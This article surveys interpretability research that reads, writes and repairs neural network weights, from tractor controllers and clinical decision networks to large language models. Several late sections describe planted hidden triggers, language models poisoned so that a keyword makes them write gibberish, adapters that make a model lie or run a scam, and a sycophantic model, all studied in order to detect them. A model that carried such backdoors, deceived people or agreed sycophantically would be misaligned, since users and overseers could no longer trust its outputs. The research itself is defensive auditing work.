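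The first edits are better evidence because the models made them before receiving any feedback. Astra's first proposal changed 60 weights and removed all the failures on the 64 paths, though the average error was still 39 centimetres. Fable ran out of space on its first turn, but its first complete proposal also made the linearised loop stable. Multiplying every gain by the same number could not have achieved much, since the damping ratio never rose above 0.32. Both models instead weakened the response to sideways error and strengthened the response to the commanded wheel angle.

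After that, the two repairs had little in common. Astra kept the trained network and multiplied groups of weights. Its final version scales the encoder weights on sideways position by 0.35, those on curvature by 1.7, and the output weights by 2.2. Along a route from sideways position to the output, these changes multiply to 0.35 × 2.2 = 0.77, so the network reacts less to being off the path, even before counting Astra's other changes. Astra also set all 32 weights on the last four outputs to zero. Oksanen compared Astra's stated multipliers with the measured gains, and they matched exactly.

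Of the two repairs, only Astra's tests a reading of the trained network. Fable set 227 of the 253 parameters to zero and replaced the other 26, calling the result a "complete hand redesign". Its stated gains also matched the measured ones, except for part of the response to heading error, but this only confirms that Fable understood the controller it had written.

The instructions did not specify whether the models should keep the network. A newer version, Fable 5.2, edited it with multipliers, as Astra had. Oksanen suggests that engineers specify which kind of repair they want, because an edit preserves what training achieved, while a replacement is easier to understand. The comparison between the models is tentative because each had only one session, and Oksanen developed the instructions during those sessions.

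### Controllers written into an empty network

Oksanen also gave both models a network in which all 253 parameters were zero. Fable's first proposal completed every test path, while Astra's failed on 14. After 25 evaluations, both controllers completed every path. Fable's scored 7.0 and Astra's 4.9, better than the repairs, possibly because a blank network is easier to work with than a dense one that someone else has trained.

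Random search from the same starting point made no progress in 1,000 evaluations. A signal from the path has to pass through four layers of weights, so if each weight is 0.05, their product along a route is about 0.000006. Gradient descent can't start from exact zeros either, because every gradient is zero.

Astra's controller has 53 non-zero parameters and Fable's has 50. Both use a cascade, a standard structure in control engineering. An outer loop works out the wheel angle the tractor needs from the curvature of the path, the upcoming bends, and the errors in position and heading. An inner loop then turns the wheels toward that angle. Close to a straight path, the gains show how the two designs whose full set is given here differ from the original:

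| Controller | Sideways error | Heading error | Measured wheel angle | Commanded wheel angle | Damping ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | −2.40 | −6.81 | −2.00 | −2.36 | 0.00 |
| Fable's repair | −1.43 | −5.85 | −2.86 | −2.86 | 0.62 |
| Astra's, from zero | −1.73 | −15.74 | −3.82 | −7.64 | 0.44 |

The same calculation as before shows that Astra's controller has a target wheel angle of −0.15e − 1.37ψ, plus the angle needed for the bends. At 10 centimetres from the path, this is less than 1 degree, compared with 3.2 degrees for the trained network. An engineer could write this part of the controller as one line of code.

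The models reached these designs in the first few turns and then adjusted one quantity at a time, much as a person would. Fable explained that it ignored the network's last four outputs because they covered only 0.2 seconds of a total lag of about 1.2 seconds. It also tried a way to compensate for the lag but abandoned it when the results got worse.

Gradient descent still produced more accurate controllers. Starting from Astra's design, it reached a score of 3.1, better than any of 196 runs that started from small random weights. But it also made most of the zero weights nonzero, so the improved controller was no longer easy to read.

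On 12 November 2026, Oksanen tested eight controllers on the real tractor, including the four that the language models had written or repaired. The tractor drove a 2.8-kilometre path in 51 minutes, and nobody had to intervene. Fable's repair had an average error of 19.8 centimetres, compared with 18.5 for pure pursuit and 12.6 for the best network trained by gradient descent. Fable's controller from zero was the least accurate, at 27.8 centimetres. All eight made their largest errors in the same places and drifted with the slope of the field, which none could correct for. The test shows that the written weights work outside the simulator, but one field with two lanes per controller provides too little data to rank the controllers.

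### Written networks as programs

The tractor controllers are easy to read because the models that wrote them started with a rule and then expressed it in weights. Networks written to play games seem to work the same way. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra only the rules and source code of a simplified Breakout and had it write a network of 20,486 weights to play the game. The network scored 517. A network of the same design scored 25 after long training, but that is probably a weak baseline, since tuned training has produced much higher scores elsewhere.

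Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, examined Astra's network. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, so the second-layer units are always fully on or off. The researchers gave the weights and the game's rules to Claude Opus 5.5 and to a fresh session of Astra, and asked each to translate the network into Python. Neither was allowed to run the network or simulate the game.

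Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested and had the same average score over 1,000 games. The two models' explanations of the network also matched. Two units detect the ball's direction, another four compute where it will come down, and the second layer steers the paddle to that spot. The network ignores the bricks. Translations of three other written networks, one of which scored only 1, also matched their originals exactly, including their mistakes.

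This is a complete description of the sort people have struggled to obtain for trained networks, but these networks contained simple programs from the start. Goworek and colleagues point out that older language models could write a good Breakout strategy in Python before they could write it as weights. Claude Opus 5, for example, wrote a program that scored 580 and a network that scored about 31. The newer ability is translating a program into weights. Recognizing handwritten digits offered no obvious program to translate, and Astra's written networks were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network.

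Kundu's experiments include an even shorter program. Asked to balance a pole on a moving cart, Claude wrote a network of 4,610 parameters with only six that were not zero. They calculate

s = x + 1.7ẋ + 19θ + 3.5θ̇

where x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and a dot marks how fast each is changing. The sign of s decides which way to push, and the network got the maximum score. An engineer who needs a design rule could simply use the formula, without the network around it.

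### Flaws planted in clinical networks

With the tractor, nobody knew in advance which weights a good repair should change. Planting a known flaw makes the test clearer. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks of 433 parameters to decide whether a request for radiotherapy planning could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. There were four rules for sending a request to a physicist, one of which applied when the requested dose limit for the spinal cord was lower than any plan could achieve.

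The researchers planted most flaws by making one rule apply in training only when another also did, so the network never learned to use the first rule on its own. In other networks, they shifted the spinal cord rule so that it took effect only when the limit was more than 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose) too low. A few had a hidden trigger, a narrow range of one input that switched off a rule. Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the weights but had no tools and could not run the network.

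The shifted rule shows most clearly how a reading can determine a repair. Suppose a first-layer ReLU unit compares the lowest achievable cord dose F with the requested limit L. The networks divide doses by 10, so the unit computes

relu(w(F − L)/10 + b)

and switches on when F − L exceeds −10b/w. With w = 2 and b = −0.52, this happens at 2.6 gray. Setting b to 0 moves the switching point to 0, which is what the rule requires, and leaves the other weights alone. In the flawed networks, the earliest such unit switched on at 2.5 to 2.7 gray, while in the others it was 0.03 or less. Claude calculated these points, reported a shift of about 3 gray, and repaired all three networks by changing between one and three biases.

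Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three parameters. Fourteen of the repairs spoiled none of the roughly 420,000 decisions tested. Random edits of the same number and size left an average error of 51% in the cases the flaw affected, so the choice of weights mattered. When Claude saw the rules but not the weights, it guessed the same rule every time, so it could not have named the others by guessing.

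However, simple statistics found the same flaws. When a network ignores a rule, its first-layer weights on that rule's inputs are small. This was enough to identify the missing rule in every network that lacked one, and a heat map would also have shown it. Claude had the advantage of working without being told what kind of flaw to look for, but it found only one of the three hidden triggers, which do not show up in the weights this way.

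It was also less reliable on healthy networks. It cleared only two of the five without being pressed for an answer. It wrongly reported a flaw in another, and its two-parameter "repair" turned 2,018 correct decisions into errors. Some of the successful repairs used weights of 100,000 or more, which are too large for the 16-bit arithmetic that many systems use to save time. In that format, nearly all of these repaired networks sent every request to automated planning, including the ones that needed a physicist.

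Retraining on correctly labelled requests repaired all 18 networks within seconds, but changed almost every parameter. Nusrat and Nusrat argue that a physicist can check a change to three parameters and trust that the rest of the network is unchanged. This is an advantage for a system already in use, provided someone tests the edited network in the arithmetic it will run on.

An even stricter test would damage the weights themselves, so that the correct value of each one is known. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) does this with a larger network that processes images and text. Rescaling and rounding a row of weights can leave a pattern in the digits, much as saving a JPEG image twice does, and an editor could use that pattern to undo the damage without knowing what the row computes. The paper also checks for this.

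Finding a flaw may not require the weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained a different set of clinical networks, with 105 to 38,401 weights, to predict deaths after a type of brain haemorrhage. They planted relationships in the training data and asked Astra to find them. When Astra could run Python calculations, it found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, including 12 in which it could see only the network's predictions. Liu and Yang concluded that success depended on the ability to compute rather than on access to the weights.

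Repair does require the weights, and it was the task Astra did worst. One network underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65, and Astra had to raise its output for them by 1.6 without changing it for anyone else. In one version of the task, Astra added 0.8 for every patient, which minimizes the largest error but leaves the group's output just as low relative to everyone else's. When given Python and a stated tolerance, it raised the group's output by about 1.5 and changed everyone else's by 0.2 on average. A short script that turned one hidden unit into a detector for the group did slightly better and took a fifth of a second.

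## Why the method weakens as networks grow

The arbiter network from which engineers extracted a design rule had about 23,000 weights, whereas a language model that fits on a laptop has billions. The number of weights is only part of what makes larger networks harder to read. They also usually have more layers between a weight and its effect, fewer named inputs, possibly more features than units, and behaviour that depends heavily on which inputs occur. Solving one of these problems may not help with the others.

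### More weights and more layers

The number of weights is the most obvious problem but probably the least serious. A person looking at one weight per second would need about 32 years to view a billion, but a computer can examine them instead, and many weights may follow one pattern. Nanda and colleagues could briefly describe a network of more than 200,000 weights because the weights formed a few waves, while AlgZoo's 432-parameter network had no such simplifying pattern.

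Depth is a harder problem to solve. The layers of a transformer share a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the list and adds its results to it, so a signal can pass through any layer or skip it. A stack of 32 layers therefore has 2³², or about 4 billion, routes from input to output, without counting the units inside each layer.

Attention layers also weaken the method because they calculate each earlier word's share of influence from the text. A path weight through an attention layer therefore includes a factor that isn't in the weight file. For example, if a route has a weight of 2 before the layer and 3 after it, the path weight is 5.4 when the earlier word's share is 0.9, but 0.06 when the share is 0.01.

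Depth already causes problems in networks with two hidden layers. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own, using the same labelled 10×10 grid as Takehi and colleagues, and asked GPT-6 Astra to describe each game from the weights. Astra recovered the layouts well, finding all nine holes in a Whac-A-Mole game and, when a briefly trained network used only six of them, exactly those six. But it wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to walk to the mole and then choose the action labelled "no-op". In another game, an asteroid dodges shots from a spaceship below, and Astra did not identify the ship as the source of the shots in any of three attempts.

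The positions of objects show up in the first-layer weights, which connect directly to the labelled squares. But to work out what an action does, a reader has to trace a path from those squares through both hidden layers to the outputs.

### Inputs without names

A language model has named inputs and outputs only at its edges. Each input token has its own row of weights, and the output layer has a row for every token the model can predict. The layers in between read the residual stream, whose individual numbers have no labels. Inspecting layer 20 is therefore like reading the arbiter's heat map without the labels "hop count" and "local age".

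Researchers usually supply the missing names by running the model on a large amount of text. They may look at what activates a single hidden unit, or neuron. They may also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Once they have named a feature in one layer and another in a later layer, they can multiply the weights on the direct route between them. The result, called a virtual weight, is a path weight with a name at each end. It depends on data as well as the model's weights, because the names came from running the model on text.

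### Three features in two units

Naming units one by one may fail if a network stores more features than it has units, so that features share units. Researchers call this superposition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the idea in *Zoom In* (2020), with an example from an image classifier, and Elhage and colleagues studied it in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

Suppose a network has to pass three features through two units, A and B, and reconstruct them on the other side. The two units have no activation function, while the three outputs are ReLUs. The network can represent the features as three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

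| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to unit A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight to unit B | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The output layer uses the same six weights in reverse. The path weights from each feature to its own output add up to 1, and those to each of the other outputs add up to −0.5. If only feature 2 is present, the outputs receive −0.5, 1 and −0.5. The ReLUs turn the negative values into zeros, leaving 0, 1 and 0. Two units can therefore carry three features without error, as long as only one feature is present at a time.

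If features 1 and 2 are both present, the outputs are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If all three are present, they cancel and every output is 0. Superposition therefore suits rare features. Only about 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one when each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs. That share rises to 57% when each occurs half the time.

A heat map of these weights would not help much, because unit A responds to all three features and unit B to two, so neither has a clear meaning. Rotating the three directions by the same angle can also change all six weights without changing any output, so the same computation has infinitely many heat maps.

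Larger networks have room for many more features. With 1,000 units, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, so thousands of features can coexist with little interference between any two. But the interference adds up when many features are active at once. With 100 others active, the noise in reading any one feature is about √(100/1,000) = 0.32, nearly a third of the signal.

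### Large weights that do nothing

The path weights of −0.5 in the example are a side effect of fitting three features into two units, although they look like inhibition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights and define them as irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Someone with a perfect list of named features could still find a large virtual weight between two features that never occur together. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen many such connections in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, between features that were never active at the same time over millions of tokens.

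Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study virtual weights in a simple case, and scored each one by how strongly it affected the output and whether it helped. In an earlier toy model, a weight's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to the computation the model was meant to learn. Measuring that effect requires running the model on data, so the weight file alone isn't enough to separate useful weights from interference with this method.

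Behaviour can depend on the data even without superposition, as when a large weight multiplies an input that never changes. Engineers could list the possible waiting times and hop counts for a chip arbiter, but nobody can list the texts that people will give to a language model.

### Evidence that neurons are easier to read

Researchers now disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its best-known examples. One was a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit in 2019, now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

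Almost none of the neurons in the classifier's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, using architectural improvements that had since become common, and found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely readable. In the smaller versions, neurons represented broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated things.

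Cammarata gives preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

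Better tools and newer models may explain much of this change, but the 90% figure also depends on definitions. Cammarata acknowledges that it would change with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as "one thing". For example, Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which could be counted as one job that grew or as several.

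*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looks at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

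The researchers also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Other researchers measured how many neurons a model needs. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. They removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also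 had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

A reply on the forum LessWrong shows why a small share can still be a large number. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The results for ordinary, or dense, models were:

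| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed fell as models grew in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed rose because the total number of neurons grew faster than the share fell. inneratom-ai also found that the model Tigges and colleagues tested keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, instead of 7.8%, if the count includes an expert that is always on.

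Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that features may share space in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons, where the interference would be too noisy. This would reconcile readable neurons with superposition, but a person who could name the neurons would still find misleading virtual weights between them.

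These results make larger networks easier to study, but most of them come from running the models on text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers originally wanted to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones outside the training data. A neuron description that works on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

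### Training with most weights at zero

Developers can train a network with fewer connections instead of untangling a finished one. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many units.

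They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it, fixing every other unit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another detects its type, and an attention head uses both to copy the type to the end of the text.

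Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. For example, two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two brackets among 100 tokens average only 0.02, which is below the threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

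Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable, and they expect these models will probably never match the most capable dense models. Interpreting each of three simple circuits by hand took about a day.

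Gao and colleagues also started from a known task each time. They think a person could find the quotation-mark circuit without examples of the task, because its parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the model. They doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit that way, because its main parts have 283 connections and the parts they left out of their account have 1,217 more.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many single weights a person could understand in such models. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One rule was that the current word is "import" or "from". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this had to recover at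 least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25%.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a good rule, on the text used to write it | Nonzero weights whose rule reliably held on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

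Nearly all the rules for the dense models failed when tested on new text, so many of them had described the sample rather than the weight. Sparse training clearly helped, but most of the remaining weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Their method might also miss weights with simple roles, because its rules only test nearby words.

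Small circuits can also misrepresent how the full model works. Jake Drori, who trained the pair of models on simple stories, warned in the title of a 2026 post that weight-sparse circuits "may be interpretable yet unfaithful". Gao and colleagues agree that fixing units at their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit shows what the full model does.

### Splitting weights into simple components

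Parameter decomposition starts with a trained network and rewrites its weights as a sum of simpler pieces. The idea is that a piece may have a recognizable function even when individual weights don't. Consider a layer with two inputs, two outputs and no activation function:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 3 |

This table can be written as the sum of two others, one with 2 in every cell and one with 1, −1 in the top row and −1, 1 in the bottom row. The first table's output depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the second's only on their difference. If the inputs are always either equal or opposite, only one of the two tables affects the output for any given input. This structure is not obvious from the original four weights.

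There are many other ways to split the table. For example, it could be split into its two rows, but both would then be active on every input of this kind. To avoid splits like this, attribution-based parameter decomposition and stochastic parameter decomposition, both from 2025, look for pieces of which only a few matter on each input. The right split depends on which inputs occur, so these methods need data as well as weights.

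Linsefors reports a 2026 result in which VPD, a decomposition method from Goodfire, found fewer active components in a model's neuron layers than there were neurons. If those layers used superposition, packing many unrelated functions into each neuron, one would expect more components than neurons. Linsefors treats this as one of several reasons to doubt superposition in those layers.

Decomposing a network into pieces requires a separate optimization, which adds work and a new source of error. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim warn that the pieces may reflect the optimization's goal instead of what the network computes. They avoid this problem by interpreting the original weights, but that works poorly on dense models, where decomposition would be most useful.

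### Bilinear layers

Activation functions are the reason that path weights fail to describe a network exactly. Pearce and colleagues, in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), studied layers that do without them. Each hidden unit in a bilinear layer calculates two weighted sums and multiplies them together. With inputs A and B, for example, a unit might compute:

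(2A + B)(A − B) = 2A² − AB − B²

The weights determine the three coefficients on the right, which are the same for every input. To combine several units, one multiplies each unit's coefficients by its output weight and adds the results. The totals show cancellation between units, which a heat map would not show.

A bilinear layer can also represent patterns that a perceptron can't. If A and B are each 1 or −1, the product AB is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. Jiménez and Lin's perceptron couldn't learn this kind of relationship between two past branches.

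A reader can simplify the table of coefficients further by splitting it into squares. For instance:

AB = ¼(A + B)² − ¼(A − B)²

Here the output rises with the size of the sum and falls with the size of the difference. In a layer with hundreds of inputs, the same procedure, called eigendecomposition, ranks the combinations of inputs by how strongly they affect an output. A person can find the strongest few without any data and begin with those.

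However, the number of coefficients grows quickly. With 500 inputs, each output has 125,250 coefficients, one for every pair of inputs and one for every square. Stacking two bilinear layers produces products of four inputs, and three layers produce products of eight, so the advantage is greatest for a single layer. Developers also have to choose this design before training, and it doesn't solve the problem that attention shares depend on the text. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, researchers doing this kind of analysis usually pick a behaviour first and then look for the weights behind it, which doesn't show what else the model contains.

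### Reading language models from their weights

The most direct evidence comes from a test in which a capable reader, Astra, examined real language models. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two models, one of which was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with the user. According to Ahmed, Astra could not tell which was which from the weights alone, but it succeeded when it could inspect their attention patterns, the share of attention each word gives to each earlier word. These patterns exist only when the model runs on text.

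Some properties of attention are visible in the weights. In small language models that read one character at a time, Astra multiplied weight matrices together to find the attention heads that copy earlier text, a technique Elhage and colleagues published in 2021. Astra used Python for this, as it did in all of Takehi and colleagues' experiments on language models.

Astra also edited Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with 800 million parameters. Changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016%, raised the model's score on a set of maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Goworek and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes the gain to stopping the model from repeating itself endlessly, not to better mathematics. The gain shrank sharply when the analyst changed how the model selected words. The higher score therefore may not show that Astra understood the weights deeply, especially since Astra could also run the model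 while working on the edit.

Goworek and colleagues then tested manual reading without Python. They trained language models of 190 million parameters and poisoned some of them so that a particular keyword made them write gibberish. Astra received one clean and one poisoned model as text files and had to say which was poisoned. It could open the files but not run any code. In other tests, it compared pairs of adapters, small sets of weights that modify an existing model:

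| Altered model or adapter | Correct choices by Astra |
|---|---|
| Poison mixed in throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Poison added after training | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two reasoning settings |

The result for poison added later is weak evidence, because a reader who guessed would get at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time. The same reader would get at least 23 out of 32 right only about 1% of the time. Astra was no better than chance at finding the adapter with a hidden trigger.

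Even when it chose correctly, Astra never identified the trigger or described the harmful behaviour. When the model had been poisoned throughout training, Astra always relied on the same clue. A few rare tokens had trained input weights in the poisoned model but weights that still looked random in the clean one. Astra took these tokens to be the trigger, but Goworek and colleagues think they were probably left over from the gibberish, which included tokens from the whole vocabulary. Like Astra's successes with the game networks, the clue came from the input layer, where every row of weights has a name.

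Auditors can do better when they can run both a modified model and the original and compare the two. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model before and after fine-tuning (extra training). This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. The comparison narrows the search to what changed, so the auditor doesn't have to explain the whole model.

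### Is complete understanding a sensible aim?

Turner and colleagues describe the ambitious version of the goal as reading a neural network like a computer program, explaining each part in a way that holds in every context. Gao and colleagues also want to understand a model's computations fully. They hope that small sparse models contain patterns that recur in larger ones, and that AI systems can eventually do much of the interpretation. Cammarata's results make that hope more plausible, because researchers who can study neurons directly don't first have to train a second network to replace them.

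Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took the opposite view in a May 2025 commentary, *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. Gao and colleagues themselves allow for a pessimistic outcome in which capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In that case, better tools would produce longer explanations that are no easier to understand.

A network can be too large to understand even when each of its neurons is readable. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token. Describing each one in ten words would take nearly 3 million words for a single prediction, and the interactions between neurons would still need explaining. The grammar task is more encouraging because it took only about 100 neurons, but it is one narrow behaviour that researchers chose in advance.

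ARC hopes for explanations that an algorithm can use without people having to understand them, but its methods don't yet work well even on tiny trained networks. Gao and colleagues suggest the more limited goal of training a sparse model to match a larger one only on an important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This would leave most of the larger model unexplained and miss any dangerous behaviour that nobody had thought to include. It is still the more practical aim for now, because researchers can test a narrow explanation by changing the larger model and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Gao and colleagues first tried this on the quotation-mark task. They altered the sparse model's signal for the type of mark and carried the change over to a dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark.
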